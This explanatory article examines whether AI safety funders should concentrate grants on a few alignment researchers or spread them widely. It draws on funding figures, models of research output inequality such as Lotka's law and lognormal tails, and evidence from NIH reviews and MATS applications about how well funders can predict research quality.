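# Funding many alignment researchers or a few: how safety funders should spread their money

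## What is a safety funder choosing between?

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also includes policy and security work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Companies and governments pay for part of this work, and philanthropic foundations pay for much of the rest. The largest of these foundations is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose money comes mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Like any research funder, it has to decide how widely to spread its grants.

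A foundation with $10 million could give it all to one established research group, or give $100,000 each to a hundred researchers, most of whom have produced little research so far. The single grant is an extreme case of a concentrated portfolio, a set of grants in which a few researchers or groups receive most of the money. The hundred small grants are a diffuse portfolio, in which many people each receive a small share.

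The choice between funding many researchers and funding a few combines three decisions: how many grantees to have, how much to give each one, and whether to back people with a record or people without one. A funder with $10 million and ten grantees can give each of them $1 million, or give one $9.1 million and the other nine $100,000 each. A hundred small grants can all go to experienced researchers, and a single $10 million grant can go to an organisation that opened last month. Grantees are often partly proven and partly new. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a 2026 guide from a careers-advice nonprofit, describes seed money from Coefficient Giving for two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab to start an organisation. The organisation had no record, but its founders had experience. An argument for backing proven people therefore doesn't by itself justify large grants, and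 someone who wants to back newcomers still has to decide how much each should get.

### Unequal results and unequal grants

The case for concentrating grants usually starts from the belief that a few researchers produce most of what matters. This is a belief about results, and concentrated grants can be a mistake even if it is true. To use invented numbers, suppose the hundred researchers get $100,000 each, and ninety of them produce 1 unit of useful progress each, nine produce 10 units each and one produces 200. The total is 380 units, and one person accounts for more than half of it. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large values make up much of the total. Human height is not heavy-tailed, because the tallest person in a group of a hundred adds hardly more to the combined height than anyone else.

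Judged by results (ex post), one of the hundred grants was worth far more than any of the others. But the funder had to choose using only what it could know beforehand (ex ante). If it could not tell the applicants apart, each had an expected value of 3.8 units, including the one who went on to produce 200.

How much the funder could have gained by concentrating its money depends on how well it can pick researchers and how much more one researcher can do with more money. Research grants may have diminishing returns, with each extra dollar to the same recipient adding less than the last, because even a brilliant researcher can supervise only so many projects. The table compares a case without diminishing returns, where a hundred times the money buys a hundred times the progress, with one where progress grows as the square root of money, so a hundred times the money buys ten times the progress.

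| How the funder spends $10 million | Output in step with money | Output as the square root of money |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 to each of the hundred | 380 units | 380 units |
| All of it to one person drawn at random | 380 units (expected) | 38 units (expected) |
| All of it to the best of the hundred | 20,000 units | 2,000 units |
| Chance of picking the best at which concentrating breaks even | 1% | about 18% |

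The last row assumes that a funder who misses the best researcher funds one of the others at random. The tail is equally heavy in both columns. Without diminishing returns, any ability to pick better than chance favours the single grant. Under the square-root rule, the funder needs nearly a one-in-five chance of picking the best researcher out of a hundred, which is hard to achieve.

The square-root column also shows the difference between average value, the good done per dollar across all the money spent, and marginal value, the good done by the next dollar. The $10 million given to the best researcher produces an average of 20 units per $100,000. The first $100,000 produces 200 units, the second 83, and the hundredth only 10, the same as a first grant to any of the nine strong researchers would have produced. A grantee's past achievements are evidence about average value. A funder considering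 a larger grant needs to know the marginal value, which is much harder to observe.

Even the marginal figure overstates a grant's impact if the work would have gone ahead anyway. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened with a grant and what would have happened without it. If another foundation would have funded the best researcher, her 200 units would exist either way, and the grant achieves only whatever that foundation does with the money it saved. If one of the ninety would otherwise have left for a job outside the field, funding him adds his full one unit. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving believes that the seed grant to the two lab researchers made a real difference. Both had other offers, and she told 80,000 Hours that the grant would probably have fallen through if her team had moved more slowly. She is judging her own organization's grant, but the detail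 about the offers makes her claim more believable.

Some grants don't pay for research directly but for field-building, which is work that brings people into a field and trains, places or supports them. Examples include BlueDot Impact's introductory courses and the MATS fellowship, in which newcomers do research under a mentor. Field-building makes grantees hard to count, because a single $10 million grant to a training programme supports many beginners.

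Nobody has a real equivalent of the units in the example. In global health, Coefficient Giving aims for each dollar to help people at least 2,000 times as much as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. This kind of target serves as a funding bar, the expected value per dollar below which a funder turns projects down. According to 80,000 Hours, Coefficient does not use the multiplier for AI safety. Its grantmakers in that field rely mostly on rules of thumb, intuition, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. They keep calculations for smaller questions, such as how many people will attend a conference.

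### How many people there are to fund

The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, up from an estimated 300 and 100 in 2022. For each organisation he could identify, McAleese made an intuitive guess at the number of full-time workers, based on its team page, LinkedIn and what its staff had produced. More than half of the active technical organisations on his list have five people or fewer. The two largest are the UK government's AI Security Institute, with 50, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, with 40.

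McAleese's numbers for the companies are probably too low. He counted only teams that work full-time on technical safety or on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), and found 30 people at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. One reader replied that Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40. Another noticed that McAleese had revised his counts for earlier years only upwards, and suggested that he might therefore be missing a third to a half of the people now in the field.

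The field's growth is harder to estimate than its size. Some of the rise since 2022 comes from a longer list of organisations. But McAleese fitted a growth rate of 21% a year for technical staff by treating every organisation as if it had always been its present size, which inflates the early headcounts and understates the growth. His two headline estimates imply a doubling in three years, or 26% a year.

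Publications have grown much faster. A language model used titles and abstracts to classify all 55,794 papers that the three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted between 2019 and 2026. It classed 9 papers from 2019 as AI safety (0.3% of that year's total) and 999 from 2026 (8.3%), not counting that year's NeurIPS. The steepest jump came in 2024, when the count rose from 101 to 370. These numbers are rough, because safety overlaps with topics such as fairness and factual reliability, and some of the papers have little to do with the gravest risks. They also leave out preprints, reports and blog posts, where much alignment work appears.

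Most of the new papers come from outside the group that McAleese counted. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with a retrievable full text, 150 had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation, training programme or funder. That is a minimum, because the search covered a fixed list of names and only parts of each paper. Even so, a funder looking for a hundred researchers has more people to choose from than McAleese counted, and many already write safety papers without a safety funder's money.

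### How much money there is

In 2017 donors gave around $9 million to AI safety, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2025 Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million, and it plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026. Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours and shared the $400 million figure with it privately. Only part of the money goes to alignment research in the narrow sense. Coefficient's technical safety team made over $140 million of grants in 2025, up from $40 million the year before.

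Dividing $1 billion among McAleese's 1,100 workers gives about $900,000 each. This is a rough figure because the headcount is a year older than the budget, some of the money buys computing power, and companies and governments already pay many of those workers. But it shows why the choice has become pressing. A funder whose budget more than doubles in a year has to give its existing grantees far more, find many new ones, or leave money unspent.

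Much larger sums may follow from the AI companies themselves. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and trading began the next day (Anthropic, 2026). Its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which comes to $112 billion at that price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). The company's filing describes these pledges as voluntary and revocable. The founders may also have to wait up to a year to sell their shares (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

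Anthropic has also moved 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $74 billion at the 23 November closing price. Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion of their stock, and the company's matching contributions would add roughly $53 billion. None of this money is available to spend yet. The fund has no timetable for giving, and Pollard notes that many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

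The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held about $167 billion at the end of 2025 and gave away only about $41 million that year. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that takes the $167 billion figure from a tax filing the newspaper obtained. The foundation's giving has since sped up. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) reports that it approved $1 billion in commitments in the past eight months and has already paid out several hundred million dollars of that.

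How much of this will reach AI safety, let alone alignment research, is very uncertain. Nan Ransohoff of Stripe has estimated that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could together give $37 billion to $100 billion a year. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects about $40 billion a year of new giving from AI wealth. Stan (2026) reports Berger's projection in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, but warns that it depends on Anthropic and OpenAI both going public. Those totals cover every cause. If 3% of Ransohoff's lower figure went to AI safety, that would be $1.1 billion a year, about as much as Coefficient plans to spend in 2026.

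The gifts so far have mostly gone to causes other than alignment. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) names 163 community nonprofits that will share $50 million, and *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces more than $125 million for the foundation's work on scientific datasets. The foundation's "AI resilience" programme comes closer to alignment. OpenAI has said the programme will support independent testing, industry standards and foundational research on model safety. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Foundation launches 130m AI resilience push* puts the programme at over $130 million, but that sum also has to cover biological threats, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. For Anthropic, Canelakes lists $200 million for work on AI and the labour market and $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits. Any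 money for safety may arrive slowly, because funders are short of people to assess grants.

### What funders do now

Existing grants include examples of both ways of spending the $10 million. The first three rows of the table below come from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* and stop at 2024, before Coefficient's rapid expansion. The last row comes from *OpenAI Funds Research*, a summary of the British programme by the consultancy Gend.

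| Funder | Median AI safety grant | Mean AI safety grant |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (as Open Philanthropy) | $257,000 | $1.67 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $100,000 | $274,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $25,000 | no figure |
| The Alignment Project (UK AI Security Institute) | no figure; maximum £1 million | no figure |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and most of its recipients are organisations. The Long-Term Future Fund supports individuals and small groups who want to retrain, change careers or do independent research. The Alignment Project pays for independent alignment research, and OpenAI added $7.5 million to its budget in February 2026.

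Judged by grant size, philanthropic money for AI safety was already concentrated before the recent growth. Half of Open Philanthropy's safety grants were $257,000 or less, while the average grant was six and a half times that, so the smaller half of the grants received at most about 8% of the money. By the same calculation, the smaller half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants received at most 18%. Small grants were also a minor part of the field's spending. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund spent about $4.3 million on AI safety, compared with $46 million from Open Philanthropy and $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

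Stan reports that Redwood Research runs on a recent grant of $36 million from Coefficient Giving, well over the $10 million in the example. In 2025, McAleese estimated that Redwood had ten technical staff.

However, grant sizes make the money look more concentrated on individuals than it is. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that an employee costs an organisation about twice their gross salary, or around $300,000 a year at a small company such as the alignment start-up Conjecture. At that rate, Open Philanthropy's mean grant pays for five or six people for a year, and $10 million pays for thirty-three. A funder who gives the whole $10 million to one established group will therefore still support dozens of researchers, but the group's leaders will choose them.

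## How unequal is research output?

Scientists differ greatly in how much they publish and how often others cite them, but rarely by as much as in the invented example above, where one researcher in a hundred produced more than half of the progress. Nearly all the evidence comes from other fields, such as physics, mathematics and genetics, so it applies to alignment only by analogy.

### Papers and citations

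The oldest result is Lotka's law. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted the papers of individual chemists and physicists and found that the number of authors with *n* papers falls roughly as 1/*n*². For every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two, 11 with three and one with ten. Under this rule, about 61% of authors never write a second paper. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, the most prolific 1% of authors write about 19% of all papers.

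*The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) is a far larger count, covering 633,263 people in 198 samples. More than three-quarters of them were researchers, and the rest were entertainers, politicians and athletes. For each of 54 academic fields, O'Boyle and Aguinis took the five journals with the highest impact factors (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal) and counted each author's articles there between January 2000 and June 2009. They then compared the normal distribution, or bell curve, which personnel psychologists usually assumed, with a power law, or Pareto distribution, in which the number of people falls as a fixed power of their output, as in Lotka's law.

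A power law fitted the number of papers per author better than a bell curve did in all 54 fields. In agriculture, about 35 of the 25,006 authors would have ten or more papers under a bell curve, but 460 did. Those 460 were under 2% of the authors and had at least 9% of the author credits.

Paper counts give a minor result the same weight as a breakthrough. *How much does performance differ between people?*, a 2021 literature review by Daniel and Todd, also covers citations. Across the fields it compares, the top 1% of performers account for between about 4% and more than 80% of the total, with the figures for science at the lower end.

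| Measure of scientific output | Share of the top 10% | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Papers, scientists with long careers | 24% | 4.0% |
| Citations, scientists with long careers | 34% | 7.2% |
| Papers in *Nature*, credit split among co-authors | 38% | 14% |
| Citations of papers in *Nature*, credit split among co-authors | 51% | 26% |

The two career rows describe physicists who kept publishing for at least 20 years, and the percentages come from a statistical model of their records rather than from the raw counts. The *Nature* rows leave out scientists with low totals. Lotka counted everyone with a paper, including the majority who wrote just one. The career rows exclude such people, which is probably the main reason the top 1% have 4% of the papers in those rows but would have 19% under Lotka's rule.

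Daniel and Todd put the top 1%'s share of output at 3.7% in jobs such as cook. Paper counts among physicists with long careers are therefore hardly more unequal than output among cooks.

The much larger figures that people quote about talent come from business and entertainment. Among companies from the start-up programme Y Combinator, the top 1% account for more than 80% of the founders' equity. Among novelists who spent at least six weeks on the *New York Times* bestseller list, the top 1% account for 46% of all the weeks. A novel can sell to millions of people at little extra cost, and a small lead over competitors can win most of a market. Science is partly similar because anyone can reuse published research for free, but a funder should not take the start-up figure as an estimate for researchers.

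### How heavy is the tail?

O'Boyle and Aguinis's evidence for a power law is weaker than its better fit in all 54 fields suggests. They compared it only with a bell curve, which was unlikely to fit well. A bell curve is symmetric, but every author in the sample had at least one paper and the average was about two, so output could be far above the average but not far below it. A bell curve also predicts almost no very prolific authors, so a few of them were enough to push its measure of misfit into the trillions. The power law did not always fit well either. In physics, which had only 1,373 authors, its misfit was about twenty times its average across the fields.

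Aguinis's group later moved away from the pure power law. *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* (Joo, Aguinis and Bradley, 2017) compared seven curves on 229 samples from many occupations. In 75% of the samples, the curve that fitted best had an exponential tail, such as a power law with a cutoff, in which very high values become rare much faster than under a pure power law. *Gender Productivity Gap Among Star Performers in STEM and Other Scientific Fields* (Aguinis, Ji and Joo) then found that a power law with a cutoff fitted best for researchers in mathematics, genetics and two branches of psychology.

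Research output can be very unequal. Joo and colleagues give an example where output follows a pure power law and the top 10% of a thousand people produce 99.5% of it. If the power law has a cutoff, the best researchers still produce far more than the typical one, but it is very unlikely that anyone produces thousands of times as much as the rest.

Another candidate is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve. It arises when many independent factors multiply. In *How much do people differ in productivity?* (80,000 Hours, 2021), his own summary of the review, Todd writes that lognormals usually seem to fit better than power laws, but that the data often can't show which is right. He suggests asking how much of the total comes from the top 10% or 1% instead of arguing about the type of curve.

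Readers of the review made a related complaint about the term "heavy-tailed", which mathematicians apply to every lognormal distribution, including ones that look almost exactly like a bell curve. One reader simulated the product of two traits, each distributed like IQ scores, and found that the top 1% had only 1.6% of the total. Daniel and Todd agree that the useful question is how heavy the tail is.

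For a lognormal, a single number answers that question. This is σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm of output. The share of the total that belongs to the top fraction *p* of people is

share = 1 − Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *p*) − σ)

Here Φ(*x*) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so a person has to be at least 2.33 standard deviations above the middle to be in the top 1%. To get the group's share of output, the formula weights each person by what they produce, which moves the whole bell curve up by σ. If σ is 1, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new middle, and about 9% of the curve lies beyond it, so the top 1% produce about 9% of the output.

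| σ | Output needed to enter the top 1%, as a multiple of the median | Share of the top 10% | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 22% | 3% |
| 1 | 10 | 39% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 33 | 59% | 20% |
| 2 | 105 | 76% | 37% |

The citations of long-career physicists correspond to a σ of roughly 0.9. In the invented example, one person in a hundred produces 53% of the progress, which would require a σ of about 2.4.

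If the top 1% of scientists receive 7.2% of the citations, an average member of that group receives about seven times as many as the average scientist. Under the square-root rule used earlier, giving that person the whole $10 million instead of a hundredth of it multiplies their output by ten, to about 70 times what an average researcher produces with a small grant. A hundred small grants produce 100 times what one does, so they would produce more than the single grant even if the funder could identify the best researcher with certainty. The two options break even when the top 1% account for 10% of output, at a σ just above 1. If output rises in proportion to money, the single grant produces about seven times as much as the hundred small ones.

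### Ability, luck and early success

Unequal research output doesn't prove that researchers differ in ability, because luck could also produce it. If research worked like a lottery, to use Todd's example, a funder would gain nothing by favoring researchers who had succeeded before.

Modest differences in ability can also produce large gaps in output, especially when success depends on several things going right. Suppose a project has ten steps and fails if any one of them fails. Someone who gets each step right 90% of the time completes 35% of such projects, about three times the 11% completed by someone who gets each step right 80% of the time.

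*Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (Sinatra, Wang and colleagues, 2016) is the best-known attempt to separate luck from lasting differences between scientists. It followed 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years, and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. Each physicist's most-cited paper was equally likely to be any of the papers they published, from the first to the last. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for the first paper he published, while John Fenn did his prize-winning work late in life, after Yale had made him retire.

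Sinatra and colleagues call this the random-impact rule. Most scientists publish their most-cited paper in the first 20 years of their career, but the number of papers they write each year entirely explains this timing. When the researchers shuffled the citation counts among each scientist's papers but kept the publication dates, the distribution of when in their careers scientists published their most-cited paper did not change.

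Random timing is compatible with large differences between people. Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which every paper, whoever wrote it, draws its citations from the same pool. It failed, because scientists whose other papers did well also had bigger hits than the model allowed. They replaced it with

citations of a paper = *Q* × *p*

where *p* is luck, drawn afresh for each paper from a distribution that is the same for everyone, and *Q* is a number that belongs to the scientist and stays roughly constant over a career. Three physicists with about a hundred papers each had *Q* values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. In the model, a scientist with a *Q* of 1.2 needs at least a hundred papers for one of them to reach 30 citations. With a *Q* of 10 and as many papers, the best one reaches about 250.

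All the quantities in the model are lognormal, so the formula above applies to them. The variance of the logarithm (σ²) is 0.93 for luck, 0.21 for *Q* and 0.33 for the number of papers a scientist writes. On the logarithmic scale, luck therefore accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in a single paper's citations. In the average over four or five papers, luck and *Q* matter about equally. Over a whole career, luck mostly averages out, so the differences between scientists come mainly from *Q* and the number of papers.

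The lasting differences between researchers are smaller than their results might suggest. If physicists differed only in *Q*, the top 1% would receive 3.1% of the citations, less than the top cooks' share of output. The share rises to about 7% only because some physicists also write many more papers, and high-*Q* physicists write slightly more than others. Daniel and Todd attribute the spread in career citations mainly to *Q*, but in the fitted model the number of papers varies more than *Q* does. This matters to funders because money for assistants and equipment can increase the number of papers, while nobody knows how to raise a researcher's *Q*.

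*Q* does not necessarily measure talent. Sinatra and colleagues describe it as a scientist's ability to make the most of a project, but they add that the mathematics would be the same if it reflected the scientist's institution, education, gender or field. Their sample is also limited to 2,887 physicists, about 1% of the 236,884 in the database, and leaves out young scientists who left research early. Estimating *Q* to within 10% takes about 20 papers, more than most newcomers to alignment have written.

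Later studies mostly confirm the random timing, with some exceptions. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) found that a person's best works tend to cluster, but the cluster can start at any point in a career. If so, a recent success is better evidence about someone's next paper than an old success is, at least while the streak lasts. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) found random timing for scientists in general, but not for faculty members in the years around their tenure decision. Strong career incentives may affect when the best work appears.

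The most direct test of whether success comes from the person or from earlier success uses software instead of papers. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, measured the impact of programmers' work by how many other software packages came to depend on it. They reasoned that a lasting personal quality would make any two works by the same person similar in impact, however far apart they were, whereas a temporary boost from one success would produce a similarity that faded with distance.

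In Ibrahim and Zaki's main analysis of about 14,000 careers, the lasting factor explained only about a fifth of the similarity between a person's works, and the fading boost explained the rest. This split is fragile because they had no records for January 2020 to August 2022 and filled in estimates, which can look like a fading boost. When they removed the affected data, the lasting factor's share rose to 35% in one half of the sample and 100% in the other. They conclude that some programmers reliably do higher-impact work, but treat the reason as unsettled. Even the lasting factor may partly reflect visibility and a good position on the platform.

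Early success can also compound. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse that says those who have will be given more. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a study of grant applicants in which people who narrowly won an early grant later received more than twice as much funding as people who narrowly missed it, though reviewers had rated the two groups almost equally. A funder who takes the winners' later record as proof of talent is partly mistaking the effect of the first grant for ability.

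Citations spread in a similar way. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) reports an estimate that authors copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists. The estimate is based on misprints, since an author who repeats someone else's typing error probably copied the reference. A well-cited paper appears in more lists, so it gets copied more often. Copying can't be the whole explanation, because a model in which scientists cite at random and copy references doesn't reproduce the lasting differences that Sinatra and colleagues found. But copying can still turn a small difference in quality into a large difference in citations.

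One reader of Daniel and Todd's review argued that a thousand extra citations may be a poor reason to give a top scientist a much larger grant than a good one. The good scientist's work may be nearly as useful, and the top scientist may even build on it. This argument is strong where several people are working towards the same result, but weaker where the best researcher chooses problems the others would not have thought of.

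Joo and colleagues try to infer the cause from the shape of the curve. They link pure power laws to sudden leaps in output, lognormals to success that leads to more success, and exponential tails to people who consistently produce more than others. If they are right, the results for mathematics and genetics suggest steady differences between researchers. But they accept that several processes can operate at once. A researcher can also produce consistently more because their laboratory is better funded, so the shape of the curve is weak evidence about talent.

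### What is known about alignment

No comparable figures for alignment researchers seem to exist. The counts of safety papers in the previous section don't show how many of the papers or citations belong to the same few authors.

Instead, the field has the judgement of people who work in it. The MATS fellowship's summer 2023 programme had 60 participants, and a reader of its retrospective guessed that the top one to five would account for most of the impact. A member of the MATS team answered that this was plausible and that the team wanted to investigate it. MATS also said that one reason it selects applicants strictly is that it expects most of its impact to come from the most promising people.

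That guess implies much more inequality than there is in physicists' career citations, for which σ is 0.9. Under the lognormal formula, σ has to be about 1.4 for five people out of 60 to produce half of the total, and about 2.1 for one person to produce half. The top 1% would then produce between 17% and 42% of the total. Alignment could be that unequal, because it is a young field in which one person can start a line of research that many others join, and because MATS participants vary in whether they stay in the field at all. But nobody has tested the guess, and people tend to remember the successes.

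The ratings MATS collected from its mentors can't show how unequal research output is. Mentors rated how strongly they supported continuing each research project, and gave 18% of projects a ten out of ten and another 28% a nine. Because the scale stops at ten, a project a hundred times as valuable as the average can get the same score as one that is very good.

Citation counts for alignment research would help, but they are a poor measure of reduced risk. A paper can attract citations because it makes models more useful or introduces a convenient benchmark, without making a catastrophe less likely. A safety technique that an AI company adopts internally may never produce a citation, and citation databases miss the field's blog posts. Risk reduction could therefore be more or less unequally distributed than citations.

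Citation counts also can't fall below zero, whereas research can do harm, for example by helping to build dangerous systems sooner. Suppose the best researcher in a group reduces risk by 10 units and the others together reduce it by another 10, so she accounts for half the total. If some of the others' work also did 5 units of harm, the total would fall to 15 and her share would rise to two-thirds, although she had achieved nothing more. Avoiding the harmful projects would then be worth half as much to a funder as finding her.

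## Can funders tell in advance who will do the best work?

Funders can tell in advance who will do the best work only to a limited extent. Reviewers can usually recognise a seriously flawed application, but they are much worse at ranking the good ones, which a concentrated portfolio depends on. Even very unequal results justify concentrating the money only to the extent that the funder could have predicted them.

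### How much a weak signal is worth

Most funders know something about their applicants, but not enough to be sure who will do the best work. They have a signal, such as an interview score or a list of publications, that is correlated with a researcher's quality, meaning what the researcher would produce with a given grant. The correlation, ρ, ranges from 0 for a useless signal to 1 for a perfect one. Its square is the share of the variance in quality that the signal explains, so a signal with a correlation of 0.5 explains 25%.

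Suppose that quality is lognormal, with σ defined as before, and that the signal follows a bell curve. A candidate whose signal is *z* standard deviations above the middle will on average be only ρ*z* standard deviations above the middle in the logarithm of quality, because part of any high score comes from luck or from things that don't matter for research. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Compared with a candidate whose signal is at the median, the stronger candidate should be better by a factor of

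exp(*z*ρσ)

At the 99th percentile of the signal, *z* is 2.33. The table shows the factor for three values of σ. For physicists' career citations, σ is about 0.9. For one MATS participant in 60 to produce half of the cohort's impact, σ would have to be about 2.1.

| Correlation ρ | Variance explained | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 8.1 | 33 | 132 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 2.8 | 5.7 | 11.5 |
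| 0.28 | 8% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

With a σ of 1.5, a signal that explains a quarter of the variance cuts a 33-fold advantage over the median candidate to less than sixfold. Under the square-root rule used earlier, a single $10 million grant beats a hundred small ones only if the recipient is at least ten times as good as the average candidate. The average is higher than the median, so the advantage over it is smaller. It equals exp(*z*ρσ − ρ²σ²/2), which is 10.6 for a perfect signal and 4.3 for a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 0.5, the single grant therefore produces 43 units for every 100 from the small grants. If output instead rises in proportion to money, it produces 430.

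Funding several candidates does better than funding only the top one. With the same signal and the square-root rule, giving $1 million to each of the ten top-ranked candidates produces about 94 units, and giving $200,000 to each of the top fifty produces about 109. A weak signal is therefore good enough for dropping the bottom half of the list, but not for giving all the money to the top candidate.

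### What MATS applications predict

The closest evidence about alignment researchers is MATS (2026), a set of 31 analyses of how the MATS fellowship chose its fellows, dated 10 May 2026. It is unclear who wrote it, because it uses the fellowship's internal application records but is unsigned and sits on a website separate from MATS's own. MATS does not appear to have published the results itself. References to a "project memory" suggest the author used an AI coding tool. The document is best treated as a working document for planning the next round of admissions.

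About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme, and about 120 received offers. A language model screened out clearly unsuitable applicants and scored the rest, mainly on research and technical skills. The top 600 or so went on to the mentors, who ranked the people they wanted. This cohort's work had not yet been rated, so the tests of performance use earlier cohorts, in which mentors rated each fellow on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission.

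Several of the results use a measure called the AUC (area under the curve). It is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The first row below comes from *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, the next two from *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* and the last from *Do application features predict post-program publications?*

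| | Cohort 7 | Cohort 8 | Cohort 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in mentors' ratings explained by the application | 8% | 34% | 26% |
| Coding test and admission (AUC) | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Coding test and mentors' ratings (correlation) | −0.11 | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Application and later publication (AUC) | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

According to the summary of the analysis, applications explain "at most ~25%" of the variance in ratings, but the figure is higher in two of the three cohorts. The percentages also overstate how well applications would predict the ratings of new fellows, because the analysis fitted and tested the model on the same people. The calculations for cohorts 8 and 9 used at least seven predictors but included only 67 and 55 fellows. With so few fellows, even seven random predictors would explain 11% to 13% of the variance on average.

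The publication results have the same weakness. AUCs of 0.72 (cohort 6) to 0.78 would be useful if they held for new applicants, but they are in-sample figures and, according to the MATS analysis, would be lower for people the model had not seen. The samples were as small as 21 fellows, and the 95% interval for cohort 7 runs from 0.54 to 0.94. Fellows in cohort 9 had also had only about six months to publish.

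Other problems make applications look less informative than they are. The most serious is range restriction. Mentors rated only the people MATS admitted, who were much more alike than the whole pool of applicants. Suppose one score correlated 0.5 with quality among all 2,200 applicants, and MATS admitted the 120 with the highest scores. Among those 120, the correlation would be only about 0.2, and the score would explain about 5% of the variance in quality instead of 25%. MATS did not select on a single score, so the real effect of range restriction is probably smaller.

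Range restriction also weakens the case against the coding test. Reviewers in these cohorts could see the results, so applicants admitted with poor scores were probably strong in other ways. That would push the correlation between coding scores and performance among those admitted towards zero or below, even if coding skill matters. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight. The data do show that MATS could not use the test to rank the people it admitted, but not how the rejected low scorers would have done.

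The MATS analysis also compared application scores with results on a work test that Anthropic designed, which 87 applicants took late in the 2026 selection process. The correlation was only 0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.26. The same caution applies here, because most weak applicants had already dropped out.

Mentors' ratings are also a rough measure of quality. The MATS analysis found that a single factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variance in the four ratings. Either good fellows tend to be good at everything, or mentors form one general impression and score everything by it. Reviewers who graded the research plans that fellows wrote during the programme disagreed with mentors about who was good. Their grades correlated only 0.06 to 0.23 with mentors' ratings, and hardly at all with later publication.

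Noise of this kind makes funders look worse at predicting quality than they are. If mentors' ratings correlate 0.7 with true quality, an application that correlates 0.5 with the ratings could correlate about 0.7 with quality. In the shrinkage table, this would raise the factor for a σ of 1.5 from 5.7 to about 12. Applications could predict well above or below 25% of the variance in true quality.

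### What grant reviewers predict

Science funders have much larger samples, though the results apply to alignment only by analogy. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports an analysis of more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2008. Grants whose review score was one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The relation held after controlling for applicants' publication records and institutions, so the reviewers had noticed something that a CV did not show.

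Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percentiles, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, the score explained about 1% of the variance in productivity. The AUC for telling grants with above-median citations from the rest was 0.54, where 0.5 is chance. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

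Both results can be right. In the reanalysis, grants that scored one percentile point better received about ten more citations on average, but the standard deviation among grants with similar scores was about 600 citations. A ten-point difference in score therefore corresponds to nearly a hundred citations per grant, which adds up over thousands of grants but is of very little help in predicting which of two particular applicants will do better. The original analysis also included grants with poor scores, which are easier to tell apart from the best.

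The one exception was grants in the best two percentiles, which received clearly more citations than those with worse scores. If reviewers really can recognise the very best proposals, a single correlation understates what a funder knows about its strongest candidates. But *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* offers another explanation, the Matthew effect, in which famous applicants may attract both high scores and citations.

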